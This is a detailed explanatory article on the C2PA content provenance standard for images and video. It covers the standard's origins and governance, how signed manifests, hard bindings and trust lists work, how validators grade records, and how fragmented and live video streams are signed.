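# Content provenance standards for images and video: how signed origin records are made, lost, recovered and understood

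## What content provenance is and where the standards came from

Content provenance is the record of who or what made a media file, when, and how it was edited afterwards. Provenance standards are rules for writing this record, signing it so that later changes can be detected, and attaching it to a photo or video. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and is also called C2PA. Content Credentials is the public name for both its records and the interface that displays them.

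Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street and a news agency publishes it. Two years later, a stranger reposts it with a caption saying the flood happened that morning in another city. A viewer would want to know who took the picture, when and where, whether it has been altered since, whether a camera took it at all, and whether the caption is right. A provenance record could answer most of these questions if it were still attached to the file. It would help check the caption only indirectly, because a signed capture date two years old would contradict the stranger's story. The introduction to C2PA's technical specification describes this kind of problem, in which misattributed and miscontextualised content spreads quickly through social platforms.

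### Provenance, authenticity, detection and watermarking

C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content, but each of these "facts" is a statement that a signer chose to make. According to the same document, Content Credentials do not judge whether the recorded history is true. A validator, the software that checks a record, establishes only that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, that it belongs to this file, and that the signer's certificate traces back to a known list. The history may also have gaps, because people edit files in software that does not update the record.

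Most people call a picture authentic if it shows what people say it shows. A photographer can stage an event in front of a camera that signs every frame, and the resulting record will be accurate about the camera but useless for judging the event. Engineers call a message authentic when it comes from the stated sender and has not changed on the way, but a viewer who reads "authentic" beside a news photo will probably take it to mean much more.

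Detection software estimates, from the image or sound alone, whether media is synthetic. It has the advantage of needing no cooperation from whoever made the file, but nobody vouches for its estimate. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains in its answers to publishers that software reading C2PA data does not check whether the content is AI-generated. It extracts the information the creator or publisher put there and confirms that nobody has altered it since. A validator therefore has nothing to report about a generated image with no record. A detector, even a perfect one, would find only that the flood photograph is not synthetic, and would not show that its caption is false.

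Watermarking hides a signal in the pixels, usually a short identifier or a mark that an AI system made the image, which matching software can later read. Google's watermark is called SynthID. Because the signal is part of the picture, it can survive a crop or a screenshot that would remove an attached record. But it holds very little information, so it can point to a history stored elsewhere but hardly contain one. Detection is also statistical, and IPTC warns that software can miss watermarks or find them where there are none.

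### Metadata, hashes, signatures and certificates

Metadata is information about a file that travels inside it or alongside it. For decades, cameras have used it to record when a photo was taken, the lens settings and sometimes the location. Ordinary metadata has no protection against tampering, so anyone with free software could move the date on a flood photograph forward by two years and leave no obvious trace.

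A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that software computes from the bytes of a file. The same bytes always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash, so people can check whether two copies are identical by comparing their hashes.

A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but this check does not identify the holder.

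In a certificate, an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to a named company or product. Web browsers use certificates in the same format, X.509, to confirm that a bank's site belongs to the bank.

C2PA assembled its system from these established parts. The signing software puts a hash of the photo into a record, called the manifest, and signs the record with a key backed by a certificate. If someone later changes the photo, the hash no longer matches, and if someone changes the record, the signature check fails. Deleting the record triggers no failure, because there is nothing left to check. C2PA departed from the web's arrangements by keeping its own trust list, which names the certificate issuers whose signatures a validator accepts as coming from known signers. C2PA says the list is needed to ensure that only trusted parties can issue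 Content Credentials.

### How two projects became one standard

Some of the groundwork came from archives. John Collomosse, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, led a project called ARCHANGEL with the UK's National Archives. It stored provenance information on a blockchain, a shared database that makes tampering detectable, so that the public could check digital records when they were released. The national archives of Estonia, Norway, Australia and the United States took part in the trial. According to the University of Surrey's *How to know where things come from*, the project later moved into news with a browser extension that looked for provenance records of photographs online.

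In November 2019, Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with The New York Times and Twitter. Collomosse, who also held a post at Adobe Research, was a co-founder. The motives included countering misinformation and crediting creators, and Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) still listed both attribution and authenticity as things the standard should support. Meanwhile, Microsoft and the BBC were developing Project Origin, which focused on news.

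Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA on 22 February 2021 to produce a single specification. C2PA merged the technical work of Project Origin and the CAI but not the organisations themselves, although accounts often call it a merger. Its charter names both as partners whose requirements would inform the specifications. The CAI still exists and promotes the standard and publishes open-source tools for it, while C2PA writes the standard.

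According to the C2PA timeline, a draft of the first specification went out for comment on 1 September 2021 and the specification was announced publicly in January 2022, though the document itself is dated December 2021. Version 2.0 followed in January 2024 and established the official trust list. The current version, 2.5, appeared on 9 October 2026. Over those years the standard expanded from still images to almost every kind of file, including video, audio, plain text, fonts and AI models.

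In June 2025 C2PA began a Conformance Program, which vets signing products, validators and certificate authorities against the specification and a set of security requirements. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the program to the certification schemes behind Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. The comparison is fair for interoperability but weaker for trust, because signing products, unlike Bluetooth headsets, produce claims about the world that someone might want to fake.

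### Who governs C2PA

C2PA is run by a steering committee under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects. In early July 2026, IPTC listed ten committee members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony and Truepic. TikTok became the eleventh later that month, according to C2PA (2026), which also identifies Clement Wolf as chair. The founders Arm and Intel are no longer listed, nor is Twitter, which joined in May 2021. Intel was still a member when C2PA (2024) announced that Amazon had joined.

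Steering and general members take on financial obligations. The funding charter held by the Linux Foundation requires them to join the Linux Foundation separately and sign a sponsorship agreement. Using the standard does not require any membership.

The founders made chips, editing software, verification tools and news. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which each run AI generators, large platforms or both, joined in 2024. They gave the standard a reach it could hardly have had without them, but some of the companies writing the rules now also run the services where records get lost. The Conformance Program doesn't resolve this conflict because it examines individual products. A company's camera app can pass even if its social network discards other people's records on upload.

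According to IPTC, C2PA has over 400 general and contributing members, whereas C2PA's own news page gives a figure of more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. The larger number is close to the University of Surrey's figure for CAI membership, which includes individuals and non-profits as well as companies. These figures don't measure how much of the media in circulation carries a provenance record.

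### Who signs media now

AI generators are probably the largest source of signed files. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach Content Credentials to the images their systems produce, and Amazon began doing so for its Titan image generator in 2024. Signing is easy for these companies because they control the server and the key, and can sign each image as it is created without the user doing anything.

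Phones that "support C2PA" may use it to record either an image's capture or its later manipulation. Google's recent Pixel phones sign photographs as they take them, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs images that the user has edited with AI.

Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have released dedicated cameras that sign, mostly expensive models for professionals. Sony also sells a camcorder, the PXW-Z300, that signs video. Nikon suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw was discovered. As of mid-2026 no dedicated camera had passed the Conformance Program, though Google's Pixel camera app had. A validator that relies only on the official trust list may therefore recognise a phone's signature but not that of a press photographer's camera.

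Editing software such as Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere can add a user's edits to the record, including those made with AI. Newsroom image managers such as Photo Mechanic and Fotoware have adopted the standard or are adding it. Fewer newsrooms have adopted it themselves, but France Télévisions signs its daily news programme as a video file, and Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, started signing in July 2026.

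In nearly all these cases the signer is a product. IPTC explains that under the stricter rules of the Conformance Program, only hardware and software tools sign the C2PA manifest. A publisher that wants to attach its own name adds a separate identity statement with a second certificate. The agency behind the flood photograph would need both the manifest and the identity statement to show viewers which camera took the picture and which newsroom vouches for it.

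### Proving a capture and disclosing AI

The standard is meant to let users sign their photographs or videos to prove they are authentic, and to let them disclose if and where they used AI. Its promoters usually mention these two purposes together, as the University of Surrey account does. Both use the same file format, but the people involved want different things, so the two fail in different ways.

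When a newsroom signs footage to prove that a camera captured it, every honest party wants the record to arrive intact. An attacker has to create a forgery by stealing a key, feeding false pixels to a camera, or photographing a screen. A forgery that passes the checks is worse than a missing record because it gives viewers a reason to believe it. A missing record still harms the honest signer, because viewers can't tell the genuine footage from any other footage, and the people it embarrasses can more easily dismiss it as fake.

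Anyone who wants to deceive has a reason to hide AI use, and can do so without forging anything. They can take a screenshot, pass the file through a service that drops metadata, or choose a generator that never signs its output. Disclosure depends on how many generators sign and how well the signal survives, and unbreakable cryptography does little for either. The contribution of signed records is also hard to isolate. C2PA reports that TikTok has labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated through a combination of Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, creators' own labels and education, with no breakdown.

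Disclosure can also be accurate but uninformative. Collomosse argues that a bare "AI" label means less and less now that basic operations such as upscaling use AI, and that people need to know how the content was made and edited. Adobe Research makes the same argument about labels that call an image "real". This is a good argument for detailed records, though it assumes that viewers will open and read them.

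Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image in September 2026 as an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that provides only proof of capture and works outside C2PA. The image sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system can touch it. Apple's servers then develop the signed data into a viewable picture, and the company says nobody can see the data during this step. Two secure timestamps, one obtained before the shot and one after, bracket the time of capture. Apple criticizes C2PA systems for attaching provenance after capture, which it says can let a compromise anywhere along the editing chain go unnoticed. Apple is a competitor, but the distinction is real, because a signature added at the end of a phone's image processing covers whatever the software produced. Signing at the sensor still doesn't prove that the scene was real. *Apple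 Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that developers objected, among other things, that someone could photograph a screen.

The main use of C2PA may be shifting from exposing fakes to proving that footage is genuine. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, the Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) writes that people had hoped C2PA would expose fabricated footage, but that it is increasingly useful for authenticating real footage because generated video is now indistinguishable from it.

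The two purposes conflict over what a missing record means. IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA data will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. That inference would work only if most genuine media carried a record and kept it. If the agency never signed the flood photograph, or a platform dropped its record, the photograph would be as suspect as a fabricated one.

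## How a signed record is made and checked

Suppose the press photographer took the picture of the flooded street with a phone that signs its photographs. The photographer cropped it and adjusted the colours in an editing program, then sent it to a newspaper, which published a smaller copy on its website. If all the software supports C2PA, the published file contains three signed manifests, one each from the phone, the editing program and the newspaper's software. A reader's software can check them without contacting the photographer or the newspaper.

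The procedure described here is from version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, dated 5 January 2026. Later versions, up to 2.5 in October 2026, may differ in detail.

### The parts of a manifest

A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Each assertion is a single statement about the file, such as the camera model, an edit, or a hash of the picture. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and names the device or software that assembled the manifest. The signature covers the claim.

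Signing the claim protects every assertion it lists. If a forger changes the capture date in an assertion, that assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. The forger could write the new hash into the claim, but then the signature check would fail, and making a new signature requires the phone's private key.

The claim has two lists of assertions, "created" and "gathered." The signer vouches for the created assertions. Gathered assertions, such as a caption someone typed in, come from elsewhere, and the signer passes them on without vouching for them. The signature protects both lists from tampering but doesn't verify their contents, so an intact, properly signed manifest can contain a false caption.

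Cameras usually write GPS coordinates into Exif, a photo's ordinary metadata. Under C2PA, these coordinates count as the signer's statement only if the software also copies them into a created assertion, even when the picture's hash covers the Exif data.

C2PA also chose established data formats. Most assertions use CBOR, a compact binary format for structured data. The whole manifest is stored in JUMBF, a container format that the JPEG family of standards already supports.

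### Capture on a phone

When the photographer presses the shutter, the phone turns the sensor data into a JPEG and builds the first manifest. The manifest typically includes a thumbnail, a metadata assertion with the camera details and location, and a hard binding, which is the hash that ties the manifest to this file. The phone also adds a list of actions, which at this point contains only "created".

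C2PA requires every standard manifest to have exactly one hard binding. The list of actions must start with either "created" or "opened", so a reader can tell whether the history begins with this file or continues from an earlier one. C2PA encourages manufacturers to let people control what goes into the record, since a photographer working somewhere dangerous, for example, might want to leave out the location.

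The phone signs the claim with its private key and includes its certificate, along with any intermediate certificates that link it to a root authority. A validator needs to hold only the root certificates. C2PA recommends that the phone also check with the certificate authority whether the certificate has been revoked, and store the signed response in the manifest.

Next, the phone sends a hash of its signature to a timestamping authority, an independent service that adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never receives the photograph. The timestamp proves that the phone's signature existed at that moment, so it would disprove the stranger's caption without anyone having to rely on the phone's clock. But it gives only a latest possible date for the picture and doesn't show how much earlier the photographer took it. That is why Apple's Reference Image obtains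 one timestamp before the shot and another after it.

A trusted timestamp also keeps a manifest usable after its signer's certificate expires, because a validator can confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. A manifest without a timestamp becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

If the phone has no connection during a flood, it can write its own clock time into the signature as a "claimed time of signing". A validator may display this time but can't use it to evaluate the certificate. Once the phone is online, its software can add a trusted timestamp in a supplementary record called an update manifest.

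### Where the record sits in a JPEG

A JPEG file is a series of labelled segments followed by the compressed picture. C2PA stores its manifests, together called the manifest store, in APP11 segments ahead of the picture data. Ordinary image viewers skip these segments and show the picture.

This placement creates a circular problem. The manifest must contain a hash of the file, but the manifest is itself part of the file, so writing the hash into it would change what the hash describes. C2PA avoids this by leaving the manifest store out of the calculation. The omitted bytes are the exclusion range. The signing software also has to reserve space, because it can't know the exact size of the signature in advance and a longer manifest would push the picture further down the file. It therefore works in several passes:

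1. It writes a draft manifest with zeros in place of the hash and byte positions, and an empty signature with padding. C2PA recommends about 25 kilobytes of padding.
2. It inserts the draft into the JPEG, which fixes where the manifest store starts and how long it is.
3. It hashes the rest of the file and writes the hash and the exclusion range into the draft, trimming the padding so that nothing moves.
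4. It hashes the assertions, completes the claim and signs it, then puts the signature and timestamp into the reserved space. If they don't fit, it starts again with more padding.

### The hard binding

Call the bytes of the JPEG F, the exclusion range E, and the bytes that remain F∖E. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256. The phone computes

h = H(F∖E)

and stores h, with the start and length of E, in the hard-binding assertion A₀. The other assertions are A₁ to Aₙ. The claim C contains a hash of each one:

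C = [H(A₀), H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ), details of the phone]

The phone then signs the claim:

s = Sign(private key, C)

The signature protects the picture through a chain of hashes, because C contains the hash of A₀ and A₀ contains h. A validator that receives a possibly altered file F* makes three comparisons:

- Verify(public key, C, s) must succeed.
- The hash of each assertion in the file must equal the value in C.
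- H(F*∖E) must equal h.

Suppose the photograph is 3,000,000 bytes long and its manifest store takes up 60,000 of those bytes, starting at byte 20,000. The phone hashes bytes 0 to 19,999 together with bytes 80,000 to 2,999,999. A real SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal characters, but this example uses shortened, invented values to show what happens when the file changes.

| File that the validator receives | Recomputed hash | Hash in the manifest | Match? |
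|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's original | 7c1e90ab | 7c1e90ab | Yes |
| An exact copy with a new file name | 7c1e90ab | 7c1e90ab | Yes |
| The original with one pixel slightly brighter | e25f0d34 | 7c1e90ab | No |
| The original re-saved, with no visible change | 41b8c6f7 | 7c1e90ab | No |

Brightening one pixel changes some of the compressed picture data, and therefore the hash. Re-saving usually changes more of the data, because the software decodes the picture and compresses it again, and it rarely writes the same bytes even at the same quality setting. The hash doesn't measure how similar two pictures look, so a validator cannot use the mismatch to distinguish a harmless re-save from an edit that pastes a body into the scene. It also cannot determine whether the picture changed or someone attached the wrong manifest. Watermarks and fingerprints, which C2PA calls soft bindings, tolerate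 such changes, but they are used to find a lost manifest and cannot replace the hash, which is the hard binding.

Byte positions are the simplest way to define a hard binding, and C2PA's illustrations of photographs use them, but C2PA now recommends box hashing for JPEGs. The assertion lists the file's segments by name, with hashes covering their contents. The validator reports an error if it finds a segment that is not on the list. The comparison works the same way. Video files use a related method suited to their own structure.

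The exclusion range can cover more than the manifest store. C2PA lets software leave other data out of the hash, such as ordinary metadata sections, so that a later program can correct a caption without breaking the match. Because anyone else can alter those bytes too, C2PA recommends that signing software include metadata in the hash where possible, and validators report any exclusions beyond the manifest store.

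### The crop and colour change

When the photographer opens the picture in the editing program, the program first acts as a validator and checks the phone's manifest in full, including the content hash. It has to do this while the original file is still available.

The photographer crops the picture, adjusts the colours and exports a new JPEG. The original has now become an ingredient of the new file. The editing program copies the phone's manifest into the new manifest store and builds a second manifest with:

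- an ingredient assertion, which identifies the original as the parent of the new file, contains hashes of the phone's manifest and signature, and records the results of the check
- a list of actions, starting with "opened" and followed by the crop and the colour change
- a new thumbnail and a new hard binding for the exported file

The program signs this manifest with its own key and adds a timestamp. The newest manifest goes last in the store, and C2PA calls it the active manifest.

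A reader can still check the phone's signature but can no longer recompute the phone's hash to check it, because the new file does not usually contain the ingredient's own data, as C2PA explains in its introductory guide. The reader has to trust the editing program's report that the original was intact when the program opened it. A dishonest program could attach a genuine phone manifest to a different picture. The thumbnail in the phone's manifest is a rough safeguard, because the phone signed it and a person can compare it with the published version.

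A file can have only one parent, but any number of other ingredients. If the photographer had pasted in part of a second photo, the program would have listed it as a component and copied its manifest too, if it had one. A collage can therefore carry linked manifests that trace each of its photos back to the original.

If the photographer had cropped the photo in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the program might have deleted the phone's manifest or left it in place with a hash that no longer matched. Software that supports C2PA could later import the cropped file and sign a new manifest that doesn't list the crop among its actions. According to the guide, the new signer then "implicitly attests" to the crop. But the signer is usually software and has no record of what happened to the file.

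### Publication by the newspaper

The newspaper's publishing software shrinks the picture for the web, which changes the picture data again. It therefore follows the same procedure as the editing program, with the edited file as the parent. The finished file contains these three manifests:

| | Phone | Editing program | Publishing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Created | Opened, cropped, colours adjusted | Opened, resized, published |
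| Parent | None | The phone's file | The edited file |
| Hash (shortened and invented) | 7c1e90ab | b306d2f8 | 95da417e |
| Can a reader recompute the hash? | No | No | Yes |

The manifest store might be larger than the picture it describes if that picture is a small web image. C2PA allows software to compress manifests, or to keep the store on a server and put only its address in the file. The second option saves space but makes the record depend on the server staying online.

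The newspaper can name itself in a separate identity statement. Validators can use IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List* to recognise the certificates behind such statements. The list includes news organisations that have obtained these certificates, such as Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

### Removing a detail after signing

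Suppose the photographer took the picture from a bedroom window and later asks the newspaper to remove the location. The newspaper can't edit the phone's assertion, because the phone's claim contains a hash of that assertion. Instead, the newspaper's software can use a C2PA procedure called redaction, which deletes the assertion's contents and lists the deletion in a new update manifest.

An update manifest adds information about a file without changing the picture. It has no hard binding or thumbnail of its own, because the existing hash still applies. It may record actions such as publication, redaction or a change of metadata, but not a crop or any other edit to the picture.

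The redaction changes the hash of the phone's whole manifest, so it no longer matches the hash that the editing program recorded. But the phone's claim and signature are unchanged, and the editing program also recorded a separate hash of the signature, which a validator uses instead. The validator can still confirm that the phone signed the claim, and the remaining label shows that someone removed a metadata assertion.

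C2PA forbids redacting a list of actions or a hard binding, so a publisher cannot use redaction to hide an edit. Redaction does not change Exif data. If the Exif data also contains the location, and the hard binding covers that data, deleting the location from it breaks the match and the newspaper has to make a new standard manifest.

### Checking the published photograph

When a reader opens the newspaper's picture in software that supports C2PA, a validator checks the record. C2PA does not set a fixed order for the main checks, although some depend on others. A sensible order starts with finding the record and ends with checking the picture itself.

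The validator looks for the manifest store in the JPEG and takes the last manifest in it, which here comes from the newspaper. If the file has no store, the validator can look for an address in the file's metadata or in the web server's response, or for a file with the same name and the extension ".c2pa". If the file contains two stores, the validator proceeds as if it had found none.

It then checks the signature on the claim with the public key from the certificate. If the check fails, either the claim has changed since the newspaper's software signed it or the signature belongs to something else.

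Before checking the certificate, the validator reads the timestamp to find out which date to use. If the timestamp comes from an authority the validator recognises, the certificate must have been valid at that time. If the timestamp is missing or defective, the certificate must be valid today. A bad timestamp therefore doesn't invalidate a recent record, but it can invalidate an old one whose certificate has since expired.

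The validator follows the chain of certificates up to an issuer on its trust list. It also checks whether the certificate authority has revoked the signer's certificate, using either a status stored in the manifest or an online query. C2PA makes the online query optional because it could reveal to an observer which picture someone is viewing.

The validator computes a hash of each assertion and compares it with the hash in the claim. It rejects the claim if an assertion has changed, or if one is missing and there is no record of its redaction. It also rejects the claim if it finds an assertion that the claim doesn't list, which prevents anyone from adding a statement to a signed manifest.

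The validator then checks the ingredients, following the newspaper's manifest back to the editing program's, and from there to the phone's. It confirms that each is the manifest the later software recorded, and checks signatures and certificates as needed, but it skips the old content hashes because the old pictures are gone. It also reports any differences between its findings and those the earlier software recorded. If an ingredient never had a manifest, the validator notes that its provenance is unknown but doesn't treat this as a failure.

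Finally, the validator hashes the picture file, skipping the exclusion range, and compares the result with the hash in the newspaper's hard binding. If it gets 95da417e, the file is the one the newspaper's software signed.

### What the results mean

C2PA grades manifests as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the format's rules. A valid manifest also has a correct signature and a certificate that was in date and not revoked. A trusted manifest is valid and comes from a signer whose certificate traces back to the trust list. A separate check tests whether the manifest matches the picture.

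| What the validator finds | Result | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No manifest | None | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| Wrong signature or assertion hash | Rejected | The record changed after signing |
| Wrong content hash | Rejected | The picture changed, or the record belongs to another file |
| Expired certificate and no trusted timestamp | Rejected | The record may have been valid once |
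| Everything intact, signer not on the trust list | Valid but not trusted | The record and picture belong together, but nobody on the list vouches for the signer |
| Everything intact, signer on the trust list | Trusted | A recognised product signed this record for this picture |

A signature from an unknown signer is the hardest result to interpret. Anyone with a laptop can set up a private certificate authority, issue a certificate in the name of a famous phone maker, and sign a generated picture of a flood. Every hash will match and the signature will be correct. Only the trust list distinguishes this manifest from a real phone's. But an unknown signer may also be legitimate, such as a small newsroom that runs its own certificates or a camera whose manufacturer has not put it through the official program.

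The C2PA specification is ambiguous about how a validator should treat a claim when it can't trace the certificate to an accepted issuer. The definitions allow a manifest to be valid without being trusted, but the instructions for checking signatures require the validator to reject the claim. Developers could reasonably follow either reading, so one program might report an "unknown signer" for a photograph while another reports that the same photograph failed validation.

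Users can make some trust decisions themselves. C2PA recommends that validators let users add further lists of issuers. Validators may also offer an "address book" of individual signers' certificates, but it must be empty when the software ships. A picture editor who works with the same freelancer every week could add that person's certificate after confirming it by phone.

Even the top grade, "trusted", refers only to the identity of the signer. The World Privacy Forum, an outside research group that reviewed the standard, points out that C2PA has built a technical trust model although it does not aim to determine whether content is trustworthy. The word "trusted" adds to the confusion, because a reader who sees it beside the flood photograph has little reason to guess that it describes a certificate.

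### Who may sign

Anyone can write and sign a manifest, but the trust list limits whose signatures validators recognise. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, products in the Conformance Program must use a certificate from an authority on the list, and validators in the program must check the list. C2PA keeps a second list for timestamping authorities.

A company that wants its camera app or image generator to qualify must apply to the program and describe the product's security, including how it generates and stores keys and prevents misuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. After C2PA accepts the product, a listed authority can issue its certificates. C2PA says the authority may also ask for live evidence at this point, such as proof from a phone's hardware that the key belongs to a genuine device.

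The program has two assurance levels, and each certificate records which one the product has reached. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, by the certificate seller SSL.com, Level 1 has more flexible requirements, while Level 2 requires stricter controls backed by hardware. The difference matters most if someone takes over the device. Malicious software may be able to copy a key from ordinary storage, but a security chip is designed never to release the keys it holds.

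How much conformance proves also depends on who checks it. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which covers a talk given shortly before the launch, reports that participants would at first declare their own compliance. The organisers chose this because audits are complex and they wanted to start quickly. An applicant still has to document its security and risks losing its place if the documents prove false, but this is weaker evidence than an independent inspection.

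Google's Pixel 10 is the most prominent phone in the program. Adobe's *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises* reports that it reached the program's top security tier, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits it with bringing provenance to millions of people. Most other companies had to find a certificate authority ready to serve them. SSL.com announced in *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026) that it was the first publicly trusted authority to issue C2PA-conformant certificates, on 18 February 2026, about eight months after the program opened.

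An AI generator can sign its output without having passed C2PA's conformance program. A reader can find out whether it has passed from C2PA's public list of conforming products, or from a validator that checks the certificate against the official trust list.

Before the program existed, C2PA ran an interim trust list, which determined whose signatures its public Verify website accepted. C2PA stopped adding and renewing entries on 1 January 2026. Products with interim certificates can keep signing until those certificates expire. Anything they sign before then remains valid under the older trust model, although C2PA encourages developers to show such records differently from those of conforming products.

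No dedicated camera had passed the program by mid-2026, so a validator can recognise these cameras' signatures only through the interim list or another list that its operator has added. Timing is probably part of the reason. Interim certificates typically belong to products built for version 1.4 of the standard, from November 2023, and manufacturers designed many of the signing cameras now in use before the program's security requirements existed. To move to the official list, a manufacturer has to show that the camera protects its keys well enough and then get new certificates onto cameras that photographers already own. A software update won't be enough if the hardware can't meet the requirements.

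## How video and live streams are signed

If the photographer also filmed the flooded street, the phone would sign the video much as it signed the photograph, with assertions, a claim and a signature. But the hard binding, the hash that ties the manifest to the file, has to work differently.

A photograph is a few megabytes, and a reader's software normally has the whole file before checking it. A ten-minute video at five megabits per second is about 375 megabytes, and the player starts showing it within seconds. If the manifest contained a single hash of the whole file, the player could not finish checking the video until the last byte arrived.

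Streaming adds another difficulty, because a viewer may never receive a complete copy of any file the signer hashed. Services cut a video into short segments and store each at several quality levels, so that a player can switch to a smaller version when the connection slows. A viewer might watch the first minute in high quality and the second in low quality, then skip to the end. A live broadcast has no complete file until it ends.

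### Hashing an MP4 file

An MP4 file is a series of labelled boxes. One box describes the tracks and indexes where the frames are. Another, called "mdat", holds the compressed pictures and sound and takes up nearly all of the file. C2PA puts the manifest store in its own box near the start. That box has the generic label "uuid" because Chromium browsers stop playback when they find an unfamiliar box at the top level of a file.

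The signing software lists the boxes that it leaves out of the hash by name and position in the file's structure, instead of by byte range. C2PA requires it to leave out the manifest's own box and two small boxes that describe the file type and help players jump to a fragment. Earlier versions required more exclusions, but C2PA dropped them after discovering that they were insecure. For a video in one piece, the software hashes each remaining top-level box together with its position:

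h = H(o₁ ‖ b₁ ‖ o₂ ‖ b₂ ‖ …)

Here b₁ is the content of the first box, o₁ is its distance in bytes from the start of the file, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes end to end. Because the hash includes the positions, rearranging the boxes breaks the match.

Adding the manifest pushes the video data further down the file, which makes the index wrong. The software therefore reserves space beforehand or works out the manifest's exact size, then corrects the index before computing the hash.

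This method suits a short clip that people download whole. For a longer file, the software can divide the mdat box into blocks and hash each one separately, so a player can check each block as it arrives.

### Checking one fragment with a Merkle tree

Streaming services usually store video as fragmented MP4. Each track starts with an initialization segment that describes it, followed by fragments that each contain a few seconds of pictures or sound. The simplest way to sign such a video would be to list every fragment's hash in the manifest. Version 2.2 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, warns that this list could add a megabyte or more to the manifest if the video is large enough.

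A Merkle tree makes the list shorter. The signing software hashes every fragment, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. With four fragments, F₁ to F₄, the calculation is:

- h₁ = H(F₁), h₂ = H(F₂), h₃ = H(F₃), h₄ = H(F₄)
- p₁ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), p₂ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- r = H(p₁ ‖ p₂)

Suppose the signed manifest contains only r, and the player has just received F₃ along with two extra hashes, h₄ and p₁. The player hashes F₃ to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get p₂, then combines p₁ with p₂ and compares the result with the r in the manifest. If they match, F₃ is the fragment that the signer hashed, and the player has confirmed this without F₁, F₂ or F₄. The signature doesn't cover the copies of h₄ and p₁ sent with the fragment, but an attacker who altered F₃ would have to find replacements for them that still led to r, and nobody knows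 a practical way to do that.

The player must also check the initialization segment, which has its own hash in the manifest.

A ten-minute video split into two-second fragments has 300 fragments. Eight levels of pairing cover 256 fragments and nine cover 512, so the tree needs nine levels, and linking a fragment to the root takes at most nine extra hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so these hashes add at most 288 bytes. At a low bitrate of 1.5 megabits per second, a two-second fragment is about 375,000 bytes, so the hashes increase its size by less than 0.1%.

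A C2PA manifest contains one row of the tree, which the signing software chooses. Each fragment carries only the hashes needed to reach that row, which may be fewer than the full path to the root. The specification doesn't recommend a particular row.

| Row in the manifest | Hashes in the manifest | Most hashes in each fragment | Most hash data for the whole track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 (32 bytes) | 9 (288 bytes) | 86,432 bytes |
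| Five levels above the fragments | 10 (320 bytes) | 5 (160 bytes) | 48,320 bytes |
| Fragment hashes | 300 (9,600 bytes) | 0 | 9,600 bytes |

Storing the root keeps the manifest smallest but uses the most data overall, because many fragments carry copies of the same hashes. For this video, listing all 300 hashes in the manifest would be reasonable. But each quality level and each sound track has its own tree, and C2PA requires the same manifest store in every initialization segment. If the manifest for a two-hour film with five quality levels and one sound track listed every fragment hash, each initialization segment would contain about 690,000 bytes of hashes, which the player would have to download before showing anything. A service would probably store a higher row of each tree instead.

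The tree depends on how the service packages the video. If someone joins the downloaded fragments into one file, the record no longer validates, even though every frame is the same, because each hash now covers a different set of boxes. To give that file a valid record, they would need software that signs a new manifest, with the fragmented version as its parent and "repackaged" as an action.

Some services keep one master copy and generate the different streams when a viewer requests them. Their servers must either hash and sign the output each time or, if the output is always identical, store the hashes and manifest for reuse. If they sign each time, the delivery servers need access to a signing key, which gives the service more keys to protect.

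### Signing a broadcast before it ends

A signer can build a Merkle tree only once the last fragment exists, so the tree can't be used to sign a live stream as it goes out. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) gives the example of a live interview, where nobody can know in advance what someone will say. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, therefore added two methods that sign each segment during the broadcast. Irdeto sells video security products, so it has an interest in these methods, but the limitation of Merkle trees follows from how they are built.

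The simpler method puts a complete manifest in every segment. According to *Manifest Box Validation*, the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's documentation for its validation software, each manifest also contains the identifier of the previous one. The segments form a chain, and a player can check any of them without a separate initialization segment. But the broadcaster has to resend the certificate and the other assertions every few seconds.

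The alternative, Verifiable Segment Info, sends the manifest once and then adds a small signed message to each segment. It uses temporary keys, called session keys:

1. The broadcaster's software generates a session key pair and puts the public key in the manifest in the initialization segment, along with its creation time and lifetime. The broadcaster signs this manifest with its ordinary key.
2. For each segment, the software computes a hash and signs a message containing the hash and a sequence number, using the private session key.
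3. The player checks the manifest once. For each new segment, it checks the message's signature, compares the hash with the segment, and confirms that the sequence number follows the previous one.
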